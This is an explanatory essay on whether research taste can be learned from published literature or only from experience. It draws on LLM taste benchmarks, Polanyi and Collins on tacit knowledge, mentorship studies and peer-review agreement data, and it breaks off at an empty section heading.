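# Whether research taste can be learned from the literature or only from experience

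## What is research taste, and from what could it be learned?

Research taste is the judgment of which problems, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing, made before anyone knows how they will turn out. For example, a doctoral student in machine learning might have three possible projects and time for one. She could check whether a well-known result still holds in larger systems, build a dataset that other groups would use, or investigate an odd, unexplained measurement. The check will almost certainly yield a paper, though perhaps a dull one. The odd measurement could lead to a discovery or turn out to be a bug in her code. She can't calculate which project is best, but an experienced supervisor will often have a firm opinion within minutes, and may struggle to say where it came from.

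Research taste is a form of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Researchers disagree about how people acquire it. Some think it comes only from years of choosing projects and seeing how they turn out. Others think papers, reviews, citations and discussions already record it, so a newcomer can learn it from them, and perhaps so can a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The question became practical when models began to write research code and run experiments largely on their own. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic on how much of its own work the AI company has handed to its models, lists research taste among the advantages that people still had, meaning a sense of which problems matter, which findings to trust and when to abandon an approach.

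### Definitions in use

The broadest definition in common use comes from Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. He defines taste as all the intuition and good judgment that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. These include choosing a project, but also decisions that come up every week, such as whether a strange result deserves a day's work or whether a planned experiment will settle a question.

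*TastyBench*, a test for language models that Parv Mahajan and two colleagues posted in December 2025, adopts this definition and divides it into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste is choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste is choosing how to work on it, which includes designing experiments that tell hypotheses apart and interpreting ambiguous results. For the student, deciding to investigate the odd measurement is strategic. Deciding to repeat it on a second machine before doing anything else is tactical, and she will know by tomorrow whether that was wise. She may need a year to find out whether the strategic decision was a good one, which suggests that people might learn the two kinds of taste at very different speeds.

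Anyone who wants to measure taste needs a narrower definition, because a test needs a right answer. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they equate impact with citations. If c₁(p) is the number of citations that paper p receives in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on, the paper's impact is the sum of the expected values:

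I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Given two papers from the same field and period, a good judge picks the one with the larger I(p), and a good proposer comes up with ideas whose expected I(p) is high. Tong and colleagues defend this choice with an argument from Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, reject citations as a measure of research taste. They argue that citation counts arrive years late and reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of the venue and network effects more than the quality of the research. They instead show a model the goal and results of a project and ask it to choose between the next step that the project's authors recommended and a plausible alternative taken from a similar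 paper. They treat the authors' choice as a reference point and do not assume that it was correct.

Other test builders have looked for the right answer elsewhere:

- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had language models write research proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025, and measured how closely these matched what the same research communities published in 2026.
- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers between pairs of proposals.
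- Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, collected recorded attempts by AI agents (models that work through a task step by step, using tools) and found the points where a run could have gone either of two ways. The right answer was the direction that ended better.

These standards can conflict, since a whole community may take up a direction that turns out to be a dead end, and experts may dislike a proposal that would work. There may also be no single right answer. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) treats taste as varying between researchers, so that two people can agree on how novel and how general a proposal is and still disagree about whether to pursue it. If that is right, scoring researchers by their agreement with the majority will penalize independent researchers as well as poor ones.

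In nearly all the definitions, research taste means judging work before its results are known, when citations, reviews and follow-up work do not yet exist. Recognising a good paper once the results are in is a different and easier skill.

### Four abilities under one name

Research taste covers at least four abilities. Choosing problems means finding a question worth months of work among all the possible questions. Judging proposals means comparing options that someone has already written out, as a grant panel does. Designing experiments means deciding what to run so that the result will favour one explanation over another. Interpreting results means deciding what a finding shows, whether to believe it, and what to do next. All four differ from the skill of carrying out research, which means writing the code and getting the experiment to run.

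Evidence from language models suggests that having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small follow-up experiments and ranked them, and a separate system then attempted every one. About three in five experiments from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, according to the AI auditors who checked the results. The models were less good at judging their own proposals. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written down first.

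Zhong and colleagues found a different split, between parts of a research proposal. Their models' proposals shared the problems and motivations of human researchers far more often than the concrete approaches and research plans those researchers went on to publish.

Results differed more widely between two tests from the second half of 2026. The best model that Baig and colleagues tried agreed with safety researchers on 60% of pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed problem and asked them only to design experiments and draw conclusions from them, while a separate model wrote all the code. The best model reached the same scores as the best human experts with less computing. The two tests used different models and different standards of success, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, saying that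 models "have" or "lack" taste means little without specifying the ability, such as judging proposals or designing experiments.

### Three sources of learning

The student could improve her choice in three ways. She could read published text: papers on similar measurements, the reviews they received and the discussions around them. These contain what researchers chose to write down, including their arguments for why a problem matters. She could also ignore the arguments and study the outcome record of earlier projects like hers: which ones journals accepted, what scores reviewers gave and how many citations followed. Or she could learn from direct experience by picking a project, carrying it through and seeing what happens.

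"Learned from the literature" can mean learned from published text or from outcome records, and much of the dispute depends on which one a speaker means. Published text includes only the reasons that somebody thought worth printing, and outcome records give verdicts without reasons. A model's success at predicting citations therefore does not show that reading papers teaches taste, because the citation counts came from outside the papers. Papers also leave out false starts and discarded ideas, which is a good argument against learning taste from text but not against learning it from outcomes.

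Some material falls between the literature and direct experience. The recorded runs that Pan and colleagues collected are one agent's experience turned into text for another, much like a laboratory notebook. A supervisor's advice also passes on experience in words. Neither lets the learner commit to her own choice and deal with the result, as direct experience does.

### How models learn, and how researchers test them

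The three sources correspond only loosely to the ways developers train language models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of text that includes scientific papers. This is the closest it comes to reading the literature. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on examples of one task, such as research ideas labelled with what journals decided about them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely.

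A program can check and score the answer to a mathematics problem, but no such program exists for research ideas. Developers may instead train a separate model, called a reward model, to score the outputs of the model they want to improve. Tong and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of two papers had more citations, then used its predictions to train another model to propose research ideas. The idea-proposing model learned by trial and feedback, which resembles learning from experience, but no experiments were run and the feedback was based entirely on citation counts.

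In most tests of judgment, a judge sees two items and picks one. Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge picks the item that the chosen standard counts as better. It has to be compared with chance, the score from blind guessing, which is normally 50% with two options. Many models, however, tend to pick whichever option comes first, so Pan and colleagues asked every question twice, in both orders, and gave credit only when both answers were correct. Under this rule, guessing scores 25% (one half times one half), and always picking the first option scores zero. Their best model scored 59.7%, which is much further above chance than the 60% that Baig and colleagues reported.

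A test can also be contaminated, meaning that the model saw its answers in training. Tests of taste are especially vulnerable, because a model trained on text about a paper's success can score well without judging the idea. The usual remedy is to use recent material. Trehan and Chopra took papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of the models they tested. Zhong and colleagues included two models trained before 2026, which could not have seen any of the papers used as the standard. These two matched more of the human ideas than newer models did, so prior exposure to the answers is unlikely to explain the scores in their test. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and keep them secret. They also point out that most dedicated tests of research judgment use papers whose fate is already settled, whereas a researcher has to decide before the outcome is known.

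### The two positions

The case for experience rests on the idea that taste consists of expectations about how projects will go, and that people improve these expectations by testing them against results. The person who chose a project knows what she expected, which alternatives she rejected and how problems first appeared. A reader of the finished paper sees almost none of this, and even an expert who tried could not write it all down, because much of it is tacit. Fields also change, and the problems that most need judgment are the newest ones, which have the least written about them. Tong and colleagues argue that AI can learn taste from citations, but they accept that in people it depends on sustained research experience.

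Those who think taste can be learned from the literature can accept that it is tacit and still hold that it is recorded. An editor who cannot explain her decisions still leaves a record of them, and a learner who studies enough of them may recover the pattern. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on publication outcomes extracts a standard that review committees hold collectively and that no single reviewer could articulate. Defenders of the literature can also argue that experience is a slow way to gather a small sample of what the record already contains. Few researchers complete more than a few dozen projects in a career, while Tong and colleagues drew their comparisons from 2.1 million papers.

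Research taste could be learned entirely from the literature only if what a field rewards reflects what was worth doing, and if patterns in past decisions hold for new questions. The case for experience also depends on an assumption, that researchers get better at choosing what to work on over the years, but slow, noisy feedback may teach them little.

Forecasters of automated research care about the answer because the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats research taste as the main skill AI systems would still need to replace human AI researchers once they can do all the coding. Replacement could follow quickly if models can learn taste from existing text and records, but if they can learn it only from experiments, the pace depends on how fast those experiments can be run and produce results.

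## Why think that taste comes only with experience?

The case for experience starts from tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance by steering into each fall, and how sharply she must turn depends on her speed and lean. Hardly any cyclist could explain this, and nobody learns to ride by hearing it explained.

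In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi had already developed this into an account of how skills pass between generations. He argued that skilled people follow rules they do not know they are following. The rules they can state are only maxims, which can guide someone who already has a practical grasp of the art but "cannot replace this knowledge" (quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). The maxim "Choose problems that are important but tractable", for example, is sound advice but of little use to a doctoral student who can't yet tell which problems are tractable. She has to learn that by working beside someone who can. Polanyi wrote that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master himself does not know (passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*).

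In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) Polanyi applied the idea to the choice of problems. He took up the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* that searching for an answer is either unnecessary, because you already know what you are looking for, or hopeless, because you don't. Since scientists do find good problems, Polanyi concluded that they sense a hidden answer before they can say what it is, and that this sense guides their search. If he was right, problem choice is tacit from the start, and a scientist who wrote down her reasons for choosing a problem would leave out the most important one.

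This argument supports less than people sometimes claim. It shows that stated rules are not enough, but a large supply of examples might be. Polanyi's apprentice learns from someone else's example, so the argument doesn't show that she needs to choose her own projects and watch them fail.

### Copying a laser from paper

Polanyi reasoned mostly from everyday skills. The sociologist Harry Collins investigated whether scientists could learn a technique by reading about it. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970. It was not large, the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at all seven laboratories,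 and later at the five North American ones from which the technique had reached Britain.

None of the scientists interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed.

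Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Builders also left out details that they did not know mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and it took an experienced builder to notice. Other details mattered less than the builders supposed. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they needed very precise machining. A group that tried to follow these instructions could not make the electrodes. Another group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

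Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, found a similar delay decades later. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian physicists' measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Collins attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western laboratories.

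These studies concern carrying out research, not research taste. Collins also warned that his laser was an untypical case, since the field was new and much of the relevant knowledge was contained in visible apparatus. But the story does include one episode about taste, in which the Canadian inventors went ahead despite written and verbal assurances that their principle could not possibly work, and a journal referee then rejected their first article as not particularly interesting. A newcomer who took her taste from the literature of the day would probably not have worked on the TEA laser. But the referee, who presumably had experience, did not see its value either.

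### Which kind of tacit knowledge is taste?

Whether anyone could write taste down depends on why it is tacit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten because people keep secrets, assume that everyone knows it, or fail to realise that a detail matters. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body and brain. A cyclist, for example, could not use the equations for riding a bicycle quickly enough even if she had them. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living among those who share it. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins sees individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge, and that he includes in it laboratory skills that spread only when people carry them from place to place.

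Research taste appears to contain all three kinds. Suppose the student's supervisor tells her to drop an odd measurement. The supervisor may know that two other groups chased the same effect and quietly gave up. That knowledge is relational, and she could pass it on in one sentence. The supervisor may also have seen so many faulty measurements that this one looks wrong to her, which is closer to the somatic kind. Or she may sense that researchers in the field have lost interest in such effects and nobody will read the paper. That knowledge is collective, and it may no longer be true in three years.

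Relational knowledge can be put into words with effort, and sometimes so can knowledge that seems to be pure intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first explain how. Interviewers asked them about specific incidents and drew out a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training course for new staff. Until someone has interviewed research supervisors in the same way, nobody can assume that their hunches can't be put into words too.

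Somatic knowledge is hard to teach because human speed and memory are limited, so a learner with other limits might still extract it from enough examples. Collective knowledge is the hardest to write down, since any written version goes out of date as the community changes. Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is more about learning a language or a culture than about passing on separate pieces of information. His opponents can use the same comparison, because people can learn a good deal of a language from texts, and some researchers hold that publication records contain a field's collective judgment. The collective part of taste is therefore the strongest reason to think that experience is necessary, but it is also the part that the two camps dispute most directly.

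### Do great scientists teach taste or select for it?

If taste passes from person to person, the students of outstanding scientists should acquire more of it. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) draws on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. Nearly all of them stressed finding problems as well as solving them. They said that taste in choosing fundamental problems mattered most, and typically that they had acquired it while training in exceptional laboratories. One had learned there that an unimportant experiment is just as hard as an important one, and often harder. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young men under at least one Nobel prizewinner.

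This evidence has no comparison group. Other students passed through the same laboratories without becoming laureates, and they might remember the same lessons. Merton's own figures also suggest selection. Six universities awarded 22% of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the doctorates earned by future laureates. Those universities attracted a disproportionate share of the most promising students to begin with.

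Masters and apprentices chose each other, which Zuckerman called "bilateral associative selection". Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg take up the phrase in *Social stratification in science*, in their work on the British scientific elite. A student who can pick out a future laureate already has some taste. According to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, most of the laureates had been quite selective about their mentors and had generally chosen them before either person had won the prize.

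Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate the effects of teaching and selection. They assembled records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published almost 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors whose careers were similar on eleven measures, such as field, citations, output, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize, and Ma and colleagues counted only that mentor's students who had graduated before the prize. Mentors with similar records should attract equally able students. If the future prizewinner's students still do better, they may have learned from a skill of their mentor's that had not yet been recognised.

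They did do better than the students of the matched mentors, as the table shows. A "superstar" is someone who has won a prize, belongs to the US National Academy of Sciences and ranks in the top quarter of the field for citations. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors that Ma and colleagues give.

| What the student achieved | Times as likely, raw data | Times as likely, after controls | 95% range after controls |
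|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Election to the National Academy | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.03 to 2.0 |
| Superstar status | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.00 to 2.3 |

The controls cut each raw ratio by more than half, and only the result for prizes is clearly distinguishable from no effect. But the controls include the student's own citations, which good teaching may have raised, so the adjusted figures could be too low.

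Some details don't fit the explanation that future prizewinners recruited better students. The two groups of students took first jobs at universities of similar rank, and a sample of their IQ scores showed no significant difference. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students averaged fewer citations a year than the other group, 28 against 37, and then they pulled ahead. If they had been the stronger students to begin with, they would more likely have led early on.

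Still, no one assigned students to mentors at random. The matching covers only what appears in a publication record, while a student choosing a mentor can also visit the laboratory and learn things from its members that no database contains. Prizes also depend on nominations, and a mentor who has won one is well placed to nominate others. Ma and colleagues partly addressed this by looking separately at students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize and had time to build their own reputations, and the raw ratios barely changed.

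Even if the effect is real, it may not be an effect on taste. Ma and colleagues offer tacit knowledge as one possible explanation, but they include skills such as answering reviewers and presenting results well, as well as selecting problems. The best hint that problem choice is involved is that students succeeded more when they worked on different subjects from their mentor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. They had evidently not just inherited a fashionable topic, so what they learned was useful on new problems.

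In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than graduate mentors did. This might mean that mentors pass on taste best once a student has mastered the basics. It could equally reflect stronger selection, because postdoctoral applicants have a record for mentors to judge.

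### How fast can experience teach?

The ten-year delay in the mentorship data counts against the idea that scientists learn taste from results. If a student of a future prizewinner had used her citations to judge the research habits she picked up in training, she would have thought for a decade that they were bad.

Nanda's account of how researchers acquire taste centres on slow feedback. He compares intuition to a neural network that starts out untrained and needs a lot of varied data. Research supplies little of that data, especially about strategic decisions, so he expects strategic taste to develop much more slowly than tactical taste. He also warns that people generally become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are any good.

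Nanda's remedies are to collect more data and to learn more from each piece. Researchers can write down predictions before seeing a result, then examine where they went wrong. They can also guess what a mentor will advise before asking, then find out why the answer differed. Nanda likens a mentor's answers to labelled examples, which allow faster learning than trial and error. He also counts papers as data, though biased data. He therefore treats direct experience as the main source of taste, but not the only one.

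Kahneman and Klein give a more general account of when people can learn from experience. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the failures of intuition, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, but they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory. It develops only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Firefighting and nursing largely meet these conditions, but long-term political forecasting does not, and experts in it did no better than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

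Choosing research problems meets the first condition in part. Some cues probably predict failure, such as a measurement that nobody can repeat or an effect smaller than the noise. But the value of a problem also depends on luck, on rivals and on what researchers in the field care about five years later. Problem choice meets the second condition less well. Feedback arrives late and is ambiguous, because a project can fail through a bad idea, poor execution or bad timing. The researcher also never learns how the project she rejected would have gone.

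Sometimes the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, a laboratory head who gives her favourite project the best students and the most money may help it succeed, then take its success as evidence of her taste.

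Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found genuine expertise in physicists, mathematicians and astronomers, as well as in chess masters and livestock judges. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers did poorly. But the review covers whole occupations, and people are usually better at some tasks in their occupation than at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Physicists may likewise be expert at solving problems but ordinary at choosing them. Like college admissions, choosing problems involves predicting distant success from little information. Only direct tests can show how well experienced researchers judge ideas.

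### The arithmetic of a career

A simple calculation shows how little a career can reveal about strategic taste. A researcher who finishes one or two projects a year sees 20 to 40 outcomes in 20 years. Suppose, generously, that each one tells her whether she chose the better of two options. How many would she need before she could distinguish a judge who is right 60% of the time from someone tossing a coin? With a conventional two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number is

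n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At two projects a year, 194 comparisons would take 97 years. With the 40 she might realistically get, she would have about a 24% chance of detecting the difference, and with 20, about 14%.

The number of comparisons needed to tell skill from luck depends heavily on how good the judge is. Forty would be enough for someone who is right about 72% of the time, and about a dozen for someone who is right 90% of the time. As Kahneman and Klein point out, a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples, because the cues are strong. So some researchers could still learn a great deal from a few projects. But if strategic taste gives only a modest edge, neither a researcher nor her colleagues could tell it from luck by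 looking at her record.

A defender of experience can reply that this calculation also measures the wrong thing, because it takes more evidence to prove a skill than to acquire one. A researcher also learns from many decisions within a project, not just from whether it succeeds. She decides which anomaly to follow, which control to run and when to stop, and she often finds out within days whether she was right. If only two of these decisions a week had clear results, she would have more than 194 results in about two years.

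This reply seems right for tactical taste, but it works for strategic taste only if making small decisions trains people to make large ones. Nanda thinks it does to some extent, because improving at one part of taste often brings better concepts and knowledge for the others. But Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks often carry the resulting confidence into long-term judgments, where feedback is sparse and they have little skill. A scientist who has designed hundreds of clean experiments might likewise be overconfident about next year's project.

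Their analysis even gives a reason not to rely on experience. Where cues are weak, simple statistical rules tend to outperform experienced people because they capture faint regularities and apply them consistently. Such rules need many similar cases, a reliable measure of success and stable conditions. Research records can supply the cases, but research is much less certain to meet the other two requirements.

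### Learning by watching

A researcher would need less time to see enough outcomes if they could also learn from other people's projects. A laboratory of ten people, each finishing one or two projects a year, produces 194 outcomes in 10 to 19 years, and its members hear about most of them in conversation. They also hear what the supervisor thought of each idea at the start. This suggests a position between the two camps, in which researchers acquire taste by watching an expert judge ideas, and their own trials matter less.

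Young, who writes books and essays about learning, defends this position. He accepts that taste is tacit but suspects that practice and feedback are only secondary. He observes that some writers show taste within a year of starting, before they have had much feedback, and that beginners produce so little good work that they could hardly learn from it what good work is. In his account, students in an elite laboratory see how their adviser reacts to experiments, ideas and problems, and gradually come to react the same way, even though nobody states the reasons. He calls this enculturation. He thinks language models struggle with taste because they don't get this exposure, since their pretraining omits any expert judgment that words could not express.

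Young offers this as a guess, and his precocious writers may just be the ones he noticed. Firmer support comes from research on judging as a separate skill. path2phd's *Developing taste*, an essay on research training, cites studies in which people improved their judgment by comparing, assessing and diagnosing examples they had not produced. One study taught people to spot fractures on X-rays. The essay therefore proposes that research students judge dozens of ideas and check their verdicts against a supervisor's, since carrying out each idea would take months. But whether a bone is fractured is a matter of fact, while a supervisor's verdict on an idea is only an opinion, so a student trained this way will acquire the supervisor's taste, including its errors.

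Polanyi's apprentice and the laboratories in Collins's study fit this middle position better than the strict view that only one's own trials count, because both learned from people who already had the skill. However, go-betweens in Collins's study who knew the details but had never built a laser could not pass the skill on. Someone in the chain apparently needs direct experience, though not necessarily the learner.

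Kellogg Insight reported that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Uzzi worried that remote work would harm students because mentors pass on tacit knowledge best face to face. Referee reports, comments on drafts and recorded discussions preserve some of an expert's reactions in writing, but they leave out others, such as an adviser's expression when a student first describes a project.

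## Do experienced researchers judge ideas well?

If experience teaches taste, experienced researchers should agree with one another more than novices do, predict outcomes better, and improve over a career. Most evidence on agreement comes from peer review, in which researchers score papers for a conference or journal, or proposals for a funder. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees could agree perfectly by counting the references in each paper, so agreement alone doesn't show good judgment. But if there is a right answer and two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so frequent disagreement limits how often the average judge can be right.

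### Two committees, the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice sent a random tenth of their submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014, with 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, from 2021. The reviewers in that experiment did not know that a second committee had the same paper. The table shows what happened to its 882 papers. The numbers in brackets are the results expected if each committee had accepted as many papers as it did but picked them at random.

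| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 (46) | 107 (160) | 206 |
| First committee rejected | 96 (149) | 580 (527) | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees agreed on 679 papers, or 77%. That sounds respectable, but both committees rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on about 573 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

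κ = (679 − 573) / (882 − 573) ≈ 0.34

The two committees in 2014 agreed to accept 22 papers, agreed to reject 101 and split on 43. That gives a kappa of 0.33, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

The 2021 figure may slightly overstate the committees' agreement. Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing their reviews, and the table counts each as rejected by both committees. Without them, kappa falls to 0.31.

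The two committees agreed least about the best papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, and the most cited of these had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The correlation may be lower for accepted papers partly because their scores were all fairly high, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

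These reviewers had the easier task of judging finished papers, results included. When the 2021 organisers asked authors to rank their own submissions, even co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better, compared with the half expected by chance.

### Reviewers of proposals

Grant reviewers come closer to exercising research taste, because they judge work that nobody has done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They gave 25 real applications to 43 experienced reviewers and found no agreement about which were better. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that the reviewers' initial agreement was 0.08 on a measure like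 kappa that suits numerical scores.

The reviewers then met in four panels. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance. Members of a laboratory could likewise share a taste that other laboratories do not.

Pier's reviewers had a harder task than ordinary reviewers, however, because the NIH had eventually funded every one of the proposals, some at once and others after revision (Hamilton 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) shows that measured agreement can fall to zero when all the proposals in a sample are of similar quality, even if reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range of quality. Pier's reviewers might have agreed much more about bad proposals.

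In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used 48 proposals with the same limitation but had 412 scientists review them. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. Averaging the scores of three reviewers, roughly the usual number at the NIH, gave a reliability of 0.2 for overall impact, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

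Reviewers also scored separate aspects of each proposal, and they agreed most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting the investigator's past papers and grants. The significance of the research, the aspect closest to research taste, was among the hardest to agree on, and a reliability of 0.5 would require 17 to 21 reviewers.

Reviewers' scores appear somewhat more reliable in ordinary funding rounds, which include weak proposals. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed scores from four Norwegian funders, starting from 134,991 reviews, and found that a single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29.

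By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reported good agreement between reviewers on 24,897 proposals to a European programme. The scores given to a proposal typically deviated from their average by about five points out of 100. But small gaps between reviewers don't mean much if most proposals receive similar scores. Of the four funders, one of the Norwegian ones had the smallest gaps and also the lowest reliability, because its scores varied so little from one proposal to the next.

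### Does experience bring agreement?

Low agreement among experts would still fit the experience view if novices agreed even less. Hesselberg and colleagues expected panels with more young reviewers to disagree more, but in their main analysis the share of reviewers from the youngest fifth made no difference. Age is only a rough stand-in for experience, and they warn against reading much into this result.

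Specialist knowledge did not improve agreement either. Reviewers whom the funders chose for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. They may have received the most difficult proposals or known more things to argue about. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, both more and less expert pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weak proposals 81–82% of the time, but agreed on the best ones only 33–35% of the time. In management research, too, journal editors and junior researchers judging research ideas both agreed barely more than expected by chance, with kappas of 0.03 to 0.05 in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*.

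Experience with a particular funding scheme does seem to matter. Hesselberg and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 50,000 European applications in which reviewers who had already worked on the same scheme disagreed less. They may have become better judges of research, or they may simply have learned what that scheme's scores were supposed to mean.

### Can experts predict results?

Being able to predict how an experiment will turn out helps a researcher decide whether to run it. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to predict how hard people would work at a dull task under 15 different incentives, including payments and psychological nudges. The average of their forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But full professors did no better than junior academics, and accuracy did not depend on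 citations or field.

As a group, the experts predicted the results more accurately than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 incentives. This counts somewhat against the view that taste comes only from experience, because choosing a project means ranking options. A researcher who overestimates every effect by the same amount can still pick the best experiment.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection of studies, with 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, expertise in the relevant field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. But some people did well across many studies, so forecasting ability is real even if academic experience explains little of it.

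Experts had a larger advantage in a March 2026 study, *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues asked 127 economics professors and a large sample of German adults to predict support for higher education spending in a survey. Actual support was 77%, while the professors predicted 65% on average and the public 47%. But specialists in the economics of education had little or no advantage over other economists. The professors may have learned general habits of reasoning, or people who reason well may be more likely to become professors.

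Knowledge of a topic helped in at least one case. UCLA Anderson Review reported on tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted trends such as political polarisation. Teams with a record of publishing on the topic were more accurate, and that record was a better guide to accuracy than the teams' confidence in their own expertise.

### Can reviewers predict success?

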